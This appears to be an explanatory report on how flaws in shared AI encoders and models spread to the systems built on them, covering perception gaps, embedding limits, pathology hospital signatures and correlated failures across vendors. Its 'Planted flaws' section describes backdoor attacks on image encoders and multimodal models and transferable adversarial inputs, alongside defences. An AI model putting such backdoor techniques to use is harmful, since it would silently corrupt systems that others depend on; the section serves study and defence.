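A detail that one program misses may still be present in the shared representation. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) tested how well CLIP and LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP's image encoder frozen, match pictures with captions. On the CLIP-blind pairs, LLaVA-1.5 scored 36.0% and CLIP 14.0%. On pairs of photographs that differ in whether one object is to the left or right of another, LLaVA-1.5 scored 93.2% and CLIP 1.9%. CLIP got about half the individual pictures right, so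 it was probably choosing the same caption for both pictures in a pair, just as a program must give wet and dry roads the same label if their vectors match.

The two programs use different vectors from the same encoder. CLIP matches a caption against one vector that summarises the whole picture, while LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 vectors, one for each patch. Li and colleagues trained two further versions of LLaVA-1.5 by a cheaper method. The version with patch vectors got 68.9% of the left-right pairs right, and the version with only the summary vector got 8.7%. The patch vectors contained information about where things were that the summary vector had lost. So the flaw a customer inherits can depend on which of the encoder's outputs the provider supplies. A shop that has stored only one summary vector per product photo would have to go back to the photos to recover the lost information.

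### Visual errors in late 2026

Those models are long out of date, and newer ones no longer make most of the same simple mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, and the best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The leading models now score higher than people on some spatial questions. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94.2% of questions about how objects are placed relative to each other, compared with 87.2% for people, although the model and the people answered different subsets of the questions.

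A large share of the remaining errors come from vision. Kelly and colleagues traced 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, where extra reasoning time helped much less than on text. People also do much better than models on questions that require inferring something a scene doesn't directly show, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* that people scored 93.1% and the best model scored 53.6%. They excluded questions answerable by sharp eyesight alone, but still attributed 53% of the failures to misreading something visible in the picture.

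The encoder may not have caused these errors, since a model can receive a good vector and misuse it. But the pattern is consistent with lost information. Reasoning for longer about a vector doesn't restore information it lacks, while looking at the image again may recover it. When Guo and colleagues let models manipulate the images with tools, the gap between the models and people narrowed but didn't close.

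### The limits of one vector per document

Some flaws come from the design of embeddings, so a customer can't escape them by changing provider. A typical search system stores one vector per document, scores each vector by how well it matches the query's vector, and returns the *k* documents with the highest scores. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that the length of the vectors limits which sets of documents such a system can return.

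Suppose there are *n* documents, and the system should be able to return any set of *k* of them, with a score gap of at least 2*γ* between the worst document in the set and the best one outside it. Then the number of dimensions *d* must satisfy

*d* ≥ log *C*(*n*,*k*) / log(1 + 1/*γ*),

where *C*(*n*,*k*) is the number of different sets of *k* documents. The proof is a matter of packing. Each set needs its own query vector, the query vectors for any two sets must lie at least 2*γ* apart, and a sphere in *d* dimensions has room for only so many points at that spacing. With a million documents and *γ* = 0.1, returning any set of 100 takes at least 425 numbers per vector, and returning any set of 1,000 takes at least 3,296. Google's embeddings have 3,072 by default.

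Real search engines don't have to return every possible set of documents, and the theorem doesn't show which sets fail. To test whether ordinary queries are affected, Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short documents listing what various people like, and 1,000 queries such as "who likes apples?", each with two correct documents. Leading text-embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the correct documents into their first 100 results. The models also failed a version with only 46 documents, for which 12 numbers per vector are enough in principle. Vector length can't explain that failure, so something in how the encoders learn must contribute. Training one model on similar questions barely helped.

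Other methods have different weaknesses. BM25, a standard keyword search, scored nearly perfectly on LIMIT. But when the researchers replaced the listed items with synonyms in the 46-document version, BM25 lost more than 89% of its score and fell below most of the embedding models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the text of all 46 documents at once, answered every query correctly.

That suggests using embeddings to pick out candidates and a stronger model to read them in full, as many search systems already do. But the stronger model can only read what the embedding search returns. If the search misses a relevant contract, the lawyer can't learn from the results that it exists. These findings are about text, but the theorem covers single-vector embeddings of any kind of data.

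### The hospital in the slide

An encoder can also have the opposite fault and keep information it would be better without. Laboratories stain tissue before they scan it, and differences in dyes, procedures and scanners give each hospital's slides a recognisable look. Encoders trained on slides from many hospitals record that look along with signs of disease.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten such encoders using 2,000 small images of tissue from five organs, each affected by a different cancer, and from five hospitals. For each image they took the 50 with the closest vectors, and divided the number from the same cancer type by the number from the same hospital. Only one encoder, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. For the other nine, the hospital shaped the embedding space more than the cancer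 did.

Differences in how hospitals' images look also misled a classifier. De Jong and colleagues labelled each image with the most common cancer type among its neighbours, then examined the neighbours that caused wrong labels. They used two cancers that each had images from all five hospitals, so if the hospital made no difference, about one in five of these misleading neighbours would have come from the same hospital as the image. With the encoder Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same hospital.

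Later encoders still carry the hospital signature. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) tested 20 pathology encoders in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*. On their main benchmark, a simple program could identify the hospital from each encoder's frozen vectors with 91% to 100% accuracy. Accuracy was 91% even with DINOv2, which Meta trained on natural images, so an encoder can pick up the signature without specialised training on pathology slides.

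Whether the signature does harm depends on the downstream owner's data. If one hospital supplied most of the cancerous slides, a program can score well by recognising the hospital, then fail on slides from elsewhere. A laboratory with balanced data might build a sound classifier on the same encoder. The choice of encoder still affects how likely this mistake is. Grisi and colleagues tested whether encoders placed each image closer to the same tissue from another hospital or to different tissue from the same hospital. Encoders that more often placed it closer to the same tissue lost less accuracy when hospital and diagnosis were correlated in the training data. But even the best encoder placed some images closer to different tissue from the same hospital.

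Correcting a flaw downstream does not always work. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites work by Kömen and colleagues, who standardised the slides' colours and corrected the vectors for differences between hospitals, but accuracy still dropped from one hospital to another. Giving up the shared encoders could be worse, though. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) compared twelve shared encoders with conventional image networks under eleven realistic kinds of disturbance. The shared encoders were consistently more robust and generalised better to unfamiliar data.

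### When one model both trains and tests

A flawed world model can corrupt the test as well as the product, which a flawed image encoder usually can't. Zhang and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a world model understates how easily a car skids in rain. A developer trains a self-driving car inside the model, and the car learns to drive too fast on wet roads. The developer then tests the car in the same model, and it passes because it doesn't skid there.

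A rough calculation shows how an error in a world model can affect a car trained in it. The fastest a car can take a flat bend is √(*μgr*), where *μ* is the grip of the tyres, *g* is gravity and *r* is the radius of the bend. Suppose the true grip in rain is 0.4 but the model has learned 0.6. On a bend with a radius of 50 metres, a real car will start to slide at about 50 km/h, but a simulated one will hold the road up to about 62. A car that learned in the model to take the bend at 60 will pass every simulated test, then slide off the road the first time it takes such a bend in real rain. More tests in the same model would not reveal the error, and would make the developer more confident that 60 is safe.

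Training tends to steer programs toward such errors. If the developer rewards quick journeys, the car learns to drive at the highest speeds at which the model predicts no skidding, which are the speeds where the model is wrong. If the model instead predicted skids that wouldn't happen, it would do less harm, since the car would only be slow.

A planner that measures its progress in the embedding space, as LeWM's does, can have the same problem on a smaller scale. If the embedding didn't record whether a gripper was holding a cup or only touching it, the planner could treat the job as finished while the cup was still on the table.

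Developers also drive their cars on real roads, and testing on a wet track would quickly expose the error. An independent simulator would too, if it modelled wet grip correctly. The concern is strongest for events that are too rare or dangerous to stage, where simulation supplies most of the evidence. It also grows as more parties share the model. If rival manufacturers train cars in it and a regulator certifies cars with it, a good result from the regulator adds very little to what the manufacturers had already found. Zhang and colleagues want real-world testing to continue until somebody can check independently that a world model is fit for such uses.

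### Planted flaws

Flaws can also be deliberate. A backdoored model works normally until its input contains a particular pattern, called a trigger, and then produces a result that an attacker chose. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2022) showed that a backdoor in an image encoder carries over to classifiers that other people train on its vectors, even with clean data. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed about the same, so routine tests did not reveal the backdoor. The attack worked on modified copies of encoders from Google and OpenAI, and the three defences the researchers tried were not enough to stop it.

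In 2025 Liu and Zhang extended the finding to multimodal models with an attack called BadVision. They tampered only with the image encoder, and in more than 99% of attempts this let them control the output of the models built on it. Leading detection methods did not reliably identify the tampering.

Fine-tuning offers some protection. Bansal and colleagues reported in *CleanCLIP* (2023) that further training on clean, labelled images removed the backdoors they tested from CLIP's image encoder. A year later, Liang and colleagues described a backdoor, BadCLIP, that withstood this kind of fine-tuning. A firm that uses the encoder without fine-tuning it doesn't get even this partial protection.

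Checking the training data looks more promising. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025), Huang and colleagues found that tampered examples stand out from their neighbours in the embedding space, and they screened a web dataset of about three million captioned images in 15 minutes. They also found what appeared to be an accidental backdoor in that dataset, and a popular open encoder had already learned it. But this check requires the training data, which most downstream owners don't have.

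An attacker can also tamper with the input instead of the encoder. Small changes to a picture that are hard for a person to see can move its vector a long way. In *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025), Huang and colleagues produced a single pattern of changes that misled many CLIP-type encoders, and multimodal models built on them, across different pictures and tasks. An attacker can therefore study a public encoder to prepare an input that works against companies whose own software the attacker has never seen.

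A defence can spread in the same way. Schlarmann and colleagues, in *Robust CLIP* (2024), retrained CLIP's image encoder to resist such changes and put it into existing multimodal models without retraining anything else. The models became much harder to mislead but somewhat less accurate on ordinary pictures. All of these results come from laboratory work with image encoders. Zhang and colleagues expect attackers to take an interest in world models too, because corrupting a machine's representation of its surroundings can misdirect the machine.

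### Who is in a position to notice

Suppose forty delivery firms use the encoder that can't tell wet roads from dry, and each firm's robots have two unexplained slips a year. Each firm would probably blame a tyre, while anyone who saw all eighty incidents would soon suspect the weather. But competitors rarely share accident logs, and no shared register routinely collects them. A provider that serves vectors through an API receives the robots' photographs but doesn't learn about the slips, and a provider that publishes weights for download receives neither the photographs nor news of the slips.

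A firm that suspects the encoder first has to rule out faults in its own labels, data and program. Training a second program on the raw images can help. If that program can tell wet from dry and the one that uses the encoder's vectors can't, the vectors are the likely problem. But this test requires the images and enough labelled examples to train on, and firms often borrow an encoder to avoid needing that many.

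Some of the methods used to study these flaws can also find them before they cause harm. The search for CLIP-blind pairs looked for disagreements between two encoders, so it needed no labels or known failures, but it can't find a detail that both encoders miss. The pathology researchers trained a program to predict something from the vectors that they shouldn't reveal. A customer could test for hospitals, camera models or countries in the same way, but would have to think of the right attribute to test.

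A flaw is much easier to fix in the shared encoder than in each program built on it. The provider could fix the encoder once, while the forty firms would each have to add a rain sensor. In pathology, *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) retrains ten encoders, including Phikon-v2 and Virchow2, to make them less sensitive to which hospital a slide came from. A laboratory that adopted one of the new versions would get the correction without having to collect slides from dozens of hospitals. It would still need to check that the new version worked well for the laboratory's own task, because a change that helps one user can hurt another. Meta found this when it gave V-JEPA 2 sharper outlines and the model scored ten points lower at recognising actions. Laboratories that keep using their saved vectors, or an old copy of the encoder, will still have the flaw.

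## Do systems that share a representation fail on the same cases?

AI systems from different developers fail on the same cases far more often than they would by chance. Researchers have found this in commercial speech and image services, language models and hiring software. A shared encoder is one possible cause. But systems with nothing in common also fail on the same hard cases, and if a test's answer key is wrong, every system that answers correctly is marked wrong on the same cases. Most of the evidence comes from language models and simple classifiers. Only a few tests involve frozen encoders, and apparently none involve world models.

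### Measuring how often failures coincide

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues proposed a measure called outcome homogenisation in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). It starts from systemic failure, which happens when every system a person meets gets that person wrong. For *k* systems with failure rates *f*₁ to *f*ₖ,

*H* = (share of people failed by all *k* systems) / (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₖ).

The denominator is the share of cases that all the systems would fail if their errors were independent. An *H* of 1 means that shared failures occur at that rate, and a higher value means that they occur more often.

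If three lenders each make the wrong decision on 10% of applicants and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of applicants, or 100 in every 100,000. If all three are instead wrong on 2,000, or 2%, then *H* is 2% / 0.1% = 20. Each lender's own error rate is still 10%, so nothing in its records would look unusual.

The maximum possible *H* depends on the systems' error rates. The share of people whom every system fails can't exceed the error rate of the most accurate system, so the maximum *H* is 100 for the three lenders, but it would be only 4 for three lenders that were wrong half the time. Accurate systems may therefore have a high *H* even when very few people are failed by all of them, so it makes sense to read *H* alongside the share of people failed by all.

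### Sharing data and sharing an encoder

The 2022 experiments tested the component-sharing hypothesis, which is that systems with common parts will tend to fail the same people. This is a worry about monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that share major components.

In the first experiments, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues trained some groups of models on the same data and others on separate samples, using standard benchmarks for algorithmic fairness. Failures generally overlapped more among the models that shared data. This increase was usually larger when overlap was measured across individuals than across demographic groups. Because the researchers decided which models shared data, and accuracy was almost the same either way, this is good evidence that sharing data makes failures coincide.

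The results for shared encoders were mixed. With face images, the researchers compared models trained from scratch, linear probes on frozen CLIP embeddings, and fine-tuned copies of CLIP. The models trained from scratch were the most homogeneous, followed by the probes and then the fine-tuned models. If a common encoder were the main cause of shared failures, the models trained from scratch should have been the least homogeneous. With RoBERTa, a text encoder from Facebook, the probes were the most homogeneous across four text tasks.

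*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites this work as support for the component-sharing hypothesis, but only the results on training data clearly support it. One possible explanation for the face results is that the models trained from scratch learned only from one set of face images, while CLIP had already learned from a much larger and more varied collection. Sharing CLIP may have made the models less dependent on the face images they already had in common.

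The results for probes matter more for the embeddings that companies buy or download, because a customer who receives only vectors cannot fine-tune the encoder. In both experiments, probes on a frozen encoder were more homogeneous than fine-tuned models, probably because fine-tuning lets the vectors diverge. But this compares two ways of using one encoder. Showing that sharing an encoder causes the homogeneity would require comparing several probes on one encoder with several probes on different encoders.

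### Commercial services from 2020 to 2022

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) reported the first broad measurements on deployed systems. It used a three-year audit of services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Baidu and Face++. Three services competed at each of three tasks: recognising facial expressions, recognising spoken commands, and judging whether a text is positive or negative. On each of the eleven test datasets, all three services failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Dividing the published rates gives *H* for each dataset, and the table shows four of these values.

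| Test | Error rates of the three services | Failed by all three | Expected if independent | *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 1.0% | 0.004% | about 260 |
| Positive or negative text (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 6.5% | 0.3% | about 22 |
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 12.9% | 2.7% | about 5 |
| Positive or negative text (IMDB) | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 4.3% | 1.4% | about 3 |

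The test with the highest *H* has the smallest share of cases that all three services failed on. The spoken digits have the largest share, even though their *H* is only about 5.

Those services are now old. When one improved, on average only 10% of the errors it fixed were on cases that both rivals also got wrong, although such cases had made up 27% of its errors. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's text service fixed 78 cases in the WAIMAI test that all three services had got wrong. It also began to fail on 78 others that both rivals already got wrong, so the number of cases that all three got wrong did not change.

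Toups and colleagues could not test whether the services had components in common, because the companies disclosed too little about them. They did check whether the services failed together simply because the cases were hard. In one set of facial-expression pictures, each labelled by ten people, the services failed together more often on pictures the labellers disagreed about. But all three services also failed on some pictures that nearly everyone labelled the same way.

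A second test compared two AI models and two dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin lesions, using biopsies to establish the correct answers. When both doctors were right, the models failed together almost exactly as often as they would if their errors were independent. When both doctors were wrong, the models failed together more often than that. The doctors' errors coincided even more than the models' did, so errors can coincide without a shared encoder.

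However, how hard the cases were for people did not fully explain the models' shared failures. On the darkest skin, both models failed together at a rate 8.2 points above what would be expected if they failed independently, and on the lightest skin the rate was 1.5 points below. The doctors showed no such significant difference. The models may have shared a gap, such as too few photographs of dark skin in their training data, but the results can't confirm this.

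### How hard or mislabelled cases raise *H*

Hard cases alone could produce the lenders' *H* of 20, even if the lenders used different data, encoders and staff. Suppose one applicant in five has very little credit history. Each lender, working independently, is wrong about 46.4% of these applicants and 0.9% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 0.2 × 46.4% + 0.8 × 0.9% = 10%. All three lenders are wrong about 0.2 × 0.464³, or 2%, of applicants, which is 20 times the 0.1% that the simple formula gives.

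Toups and colleagues fitted a similar model to the commercial services' results. To match them, about a quarter of the cases would have to be around 3.5 times as error-prone as the average. They considered those values quite extreme and concluded that case difficulty was only part of the explanation. That seems right for facial expressions that people label easily. A gap of that size is easier to believe in lending, where some applicants have almost no records.

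Mislabelled cases can have an even larger effect. If 2% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, three perfect systems will all be marked wrong on exactly those cases. Each will have an error rate of 2%, and *H* will be 0.02/0.02³, or 2,500. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found this effect on a smaller scale in 37 language models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a test with more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of the seven, either the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. Bradley notes that such questions are exceptional, and all 37 models got 160 questions wrong. But as models make fewer real mistakes, faulty questions will account for a larger share of their measured errors.

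Correcting for difficulty can hide a flaw in a shared encoder. If the encoder gives wet and dry roads identical vectors, every wet road is a hard case for the programs that use it. Researchers who estimate difficulty only from those programs' failures will attribute the encoder's flaw to the roads.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

*H* counts the cases that every system gets wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Because this excludes questions that either model got right, two accurate models don't look similar just because they are both usually right.

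Kim and colleagues analysed 71 models on HELM, a leaderboard from Stanford, and 349 on one from Hugging Face. HELM's questions had three wrong options each, so two models that both answered wrongly would choose the same option a third of the time by chance. They did so 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions had nine wrong options, and the models agreed 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance. Some agreement above chance is to be expected, though, because people who write exams try to make some wrong answers tempting. The researchers acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for some wrong answers being closer to the truth than others.

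They then used a regression to find which pairs agreed most. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, having the same developer added 6.6 percentage points to a pair's agreement, and having the same base architecture added another 7.6. On HELM, where architectures were often secret, having the same developer added only 2.2 points, but accuracy mattered more. The regression's coefficients there add up to about 13.5 points more agreement between two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average than between two average ones, compared with 5 points on Hugging Face. So good models from rival companies can make similar mistakes, perhaps because separately trained models represent things more similarly as they improve.

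A Llama model that accepts images and the language model Meta based it on gave the same answer to 97% of the questions both got wrong, as expected for such closely related models. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 agreed on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. The two might share a component or much of their training data, but outsiders can't tell why they agree so often.

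In a third dataset, 20 models scored 1,800 pairings of résumés and job descriptions, and the researchers compared the scores with people's ratings. The models' errors were again strongly correlated, but whether two models had the same developer made no statistically significant difference. The researchers also simulated a job market in which every firm interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would get no interview. When the firms used a variety of language models, about 20% got none. If they all used one model, the same quarter of applicants would get every interview and 75% would get none. Some of the applicants who got no interviews were presumably unsuited to the job, so not every rejection was a mistake.

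### Separating difficulty from similarity

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two leaderboards and adjusted for each question's difficulty. They used a method from educational testing, in which the probability that a model answers correctly is Φ(*aθ* + *d*). *θ* is the model's ability, *d* reflects how easy the question is, *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the total into a probability. Any agreement left over after fitting this formula may be evidence of monoculture. Most of the excess agreement shrank substantially, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

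That could mean the models were never unusually alike, but Jo and colleagues showed that the correction can also hide real similarity. They trained 40 random forests, a standard type of prediction program, to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. When they analysed the forests alone, they found almost no excess agreement, because the method counted any case the forests had trouble with as difficult. The similarity appeared only after they added other types of model that succeeded on some of those cases. The same thing happened with OpenAI's models on the HELM benchmark.

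They also proved that a sufficiently flexible theory of difficulty can make any pattern of failures look independent. Failure statistics alone therefore can't show whether models fail independently, and researchers have to justify in advance what they count as difficulty. Evidence about the models' origins can help. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, models still fell into two groups after the adjustment for difficulty, and the groups matched developers and model families better than they matched subjects such as mathematics. Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture exists there, but that the HELM data are inconclusive.

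Other recent measurements have the same ambiguity. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) reports that every language model tested got the same 282 of 4,264 questions wrong, about six times the 45 expected if the models failed independently. Like *H*, that comparison doesn't account for some questions being harder than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares patterns in the models' outputs. Pairs of models whose outputs seemed to come from more different processes failed together less often on all ten families of benchmarks, even after the analysis accounted for ability and similarity of meaning. This makes difficulty a less complete explanation, but the study did not change what the models had in common.

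When many systems are available, cases where all of them fail may also be uncommon. In *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025), Gorecki and Hardt tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks. They found clear similarities between the models, but the models rarely all rejected the same person. This is compatible with the earlier audit's finding because 50 models give a person many more chances than the audit's three services, though most people applying for a loan will encounter far fewer than 50.

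### Three models that misjudged the future

Forecasts avoid the problem of a faulty answer key, since they can eventually be checked against what happened. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events, using resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error was the predicted probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 when questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training were excluded.

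Spiro infers that the three models behave like "a single oracle with noise", but the correlation between their errors doesn't establish this. Suppose two forecasters answer every question with independent random numbers between 30% and 70%, and half the events happen. Their errors would have a correlation of about 0.95, because both forecasts are too low whenever an event occurs and too high whenever it doesn't. Spiro points out that correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, and a fair comparison would need people's forecasts on the same questions. All three models also overestimated the chance that events would happen, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points, which is better evidence of a common flaw.

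Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had passed into human forecasts, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved slightly toward what the models would later predict, but they were also moving toward the truth as news came in. After controlling for that, Spiro found no significant influence from the models. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so it can't rule out that some errors spread. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts were far more accurate than any of the three models. Less experienced forecasters might defer to a model more readily.

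The last part of the study suggests that people may have influenced the models, rather than the reverse. Before ChatGPT, people tended to overestimate events in the same subject areas as the models, with a correlation of 0.87. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28. Both figures are based on only five subject areas, and neither was statistically significant. If the earlier match was real, the models may have learned people's biases from the text they trained on. Companies using different models could then make the same mistakes without sharing any component.

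### Swapping one model for another

Researchers get better evidence about causes when they vary what two systems share and measure how their failures change. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) did this in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* with pairs of language-model agents in which the first hands its work to the second. They registered their hypotheses beforehand, ran 18,000 trials and scored them by fixed rules, so that errors by an AI judge could not affect the results.

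When both agents used the same model from Mistral, both failed in 90.0% of the trials in which at least one failed. The odds that one agent failed were about 780 times higher if the other had failed too. Giving the second agent a different model significantly weakened this link. Using a model from another company made no significant further difference, contrary to one of the registered hypotheses.

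Differences in task difficulty can't easily explain the gap between the arrangements, because the researchers changed the model and kept the type of task the same. The experiment is therefore good evidence that sharing a model can cause failures to coincide. But two copies of one language model share everything, including the parts that choose the final answer. Two companies that build their own programs on a common encoder share much less, so the effect could be far smaller for them. The agents in the experiment also passed work to one another in a chain, which rival companies' systems usually don't do.

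Bhardwaj and colleagues also warn that some common statistics for coinciding failures depend on how often each agent fails. In their data, these statistics sometimes ranked the arrangements in the wrong order, so the researchers relied on odds ratios. *H* depends on failure rates too, so comparing it between probes and fine-tuned models is safest when the two are about equally accurate.

### One vendor's features and 156 employers

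Hiring software from pymetrics comes closest to a deployed version of a shared frozen representation. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as attention to risk and speed of thought. The company turns each person's play into a set of numbers and reuses it if the person applies for another job through pymetrics within 330 days. For each position, it trains a separate classifier on those numbers, with current employees as the positive examples. The numbers come from games rather than a trained encoder, but the arrangement is similar because many small classifiers use the same description of each person.

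*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers. The classifiers recommended against 41.8% of applications on average, and those applications were usually rejected without a human reading them. If every position rejected that share independently, about 3% of people who applied to four positions and 0.02% of people who applied to ten would be rejected from all of them. Stanford HAI reports that the actual figures were 10% and 4%. This comparison is rough because some positions are more selective than others, but the researchers' own analysis also found more people rejected from every position they applied to than chance would produce.

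The researchers then ran the classifiers on people who had never applied for the jobs, which is possible because the software always gives the same answer to the same input. According to Fortune (2026), they used a sample of 1,000 applicants. Everyone in the sample got a recommendation from at least one classifier. But a person would have to apply for 25 positions to bring the chance of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

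The stored numbers are only one possible reason for the repeated rejections. Some employers used exactly the same classifier, so one rejection guaranteed another. All the classifiers were also trained with one company's method, using negative examples from one database. Some applicants may have been a poor match for the kind of job they kept applying for. Bommasani and colleagues did not assess whether the games predict job performance, so a rejection in their data is not necessarily an error.

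They also compared the results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms. In that experiment, applicants were rejected everywhere they applied about as often as they would be if the firms decided independently. The contrast suggests that the software had an effect. But such experiments use invented applicants who are designed to be similarly qualified, so we would expect fewer applicants whom every firm dislikes. There is a separate dispute about whether coinciding rejections leave applicants worse off overall, and *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether monoculture raises the risk of exclusion at all.

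### Tests on frozen encoders

Recent work on image encoders offers some indirect evidence. An encoder such as DINOv2 processes a picture in successive layers, and customers normally use the vectors from the last one. *Vertical Fusion* (2026) trained a separate probe on each of DINOv2's twelve layers. Depending on the dataset, at least one earlier layer's probe correctly classified between 18% and 76% of the pictures that the last layer's probe got wrong. Two companies using the same frozen encoder could therefore fail on different pictures if they read different layers.

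Those percentages are upper limits on what a company could gain. Any of the eleven additional probes could be right by luck, and a company wouldn't know in advance which one to trust. For the remaining 24% to 82% of the errors, the probes on every layer were wrong. The encoder may have lost the relevant detail, but those pictures may also be ambiguous or mislabelled.

*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) reports that the further an ordinary disturbance to a picture moved the encoder's vectors, the more accuracy the downstream classifier lost. The link was regular enough to predict the loss from the vectors, and it held for classifiers on both CLIP and DINOv2. If the pattern carries over to other tasks, a disturbance that moves an encoder's vectors a long way would simultaneously hurt many of the programs that use that encoder. But the tests did not measure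 whether two programs fail on the same pictures, and a fall in average accuracy doesn't show this.

For world models, the missing experiment would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could build five robot planners on one frozen encoder and another five on five different encoders, with the same training data and about the same accuracy in both groups. They would run all ten on the same scenes and count the scenes on which every planner in a group failed. Hard scenes would affect both groups, so a higher count in the first group would suggest that the shared encoder caused the extra failures. They would need to repeat the test with each of the five encoders in the shared role, in case the first was a bad one. Alrasheed and colleagues used part of this design when they paired five encoders with one type of predictor and planner, but they measured how far ahead each combination could plan.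 A university laboratory could run the rest with freely available encoders.

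## Does everyone lose when everyone uses the same model?

Firms that share a model can make worse decisions as a group, even if the model is more accurate than anything they used before and nobody attacks it. But the losses theorists have found are mostly modest, and some people gain. Much depends on whether another firm can still take up a case that the first got wrong. A good applicant whom one employer overlooks can take a job with another, but when a robot slips on an icy street, the street is no safer for the next robot. Almost all the evidence comes from mathematical models and simulations of labour markets. Only one study, on image embeddings, tests anything close to a shared encoder.

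### Two firms and three candidates

Critics had often described monoculture as a trade-off between better decisions in normal times and the risk of disaster when conditions change. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that firms can lose in normal times too. An example with invented numbers shows how.

Suppose two firms each hire one person from the same three candidates. Candidate A is worth 1 to either firm, and the other two are worth 0. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can use its own evaluator, who ranks A first half the time and last otherwise. The two evaluators' rankings are independent. Or a firm can use a shared algorithm, which ranks A first 70% of the time and last otherwise, and gives both firms the same list.

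| Rankings in use | Chance that one of the firms hires A | Average value to a firm using its own evaluator | Average value to a firm using the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own evaluators | 75% | 0.375 | – |
| One of each | 85% | 0.325 | 0.525 |
| Both use the algorithm | 70% | – | 0.35 |

With their own evaluators, the firms miss A only when both evaluators rank A last, which happens 25% of the time, but with the shared algorithm they miss A whenever it ranks A last, which happens 30% of the time. The second firm to choose never benefits from the shared list, because the rival has already hired A if the list ranks A first, and the second firm also passes over A if the list ranks A last.

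Yet the algorithm is each firm's better choice, whatever the rival does. If the rival uses its own evaluator, a firm with the algorithm gets A 70% of the time when it chooses first and 35% when it chooses second, for an average of 0.525. With its own evaluator, it would average 0.375. If the rival uses the algorithm, the firm averages 0.35 with the algorithm and 0.325 without it. So both firms adopt the algorithm and average 0.35, although each would average 0.375 if both used their own evaluators.

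This trap only exists if the algorithm finds A between 67% and 75% of the time. Below 67%, a firm whose rival had adopted the algorithm would do better to keep its own evaluator. Above 75%, the firms would do better sharing the algorithm than they had done with their own evaluators, so a modest improvement in accuracy is more dangerous here than a large one.

### The general result

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms choose from any number of candidates, and each ranking is a noisy version of the true order. Their theorem needs two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must still be worth more, on average, than the runner-up on that list. If this holds, a hiring committee would make a better second hire by ranking everyone afresh the next day than by working down its old list. Second, a firm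 choosing second must do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking, since the rival is then more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

When both conditions hold, no matter how accurate the firms' own evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would adopt out of self-interest but that would leave them worse off. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows down every driver.

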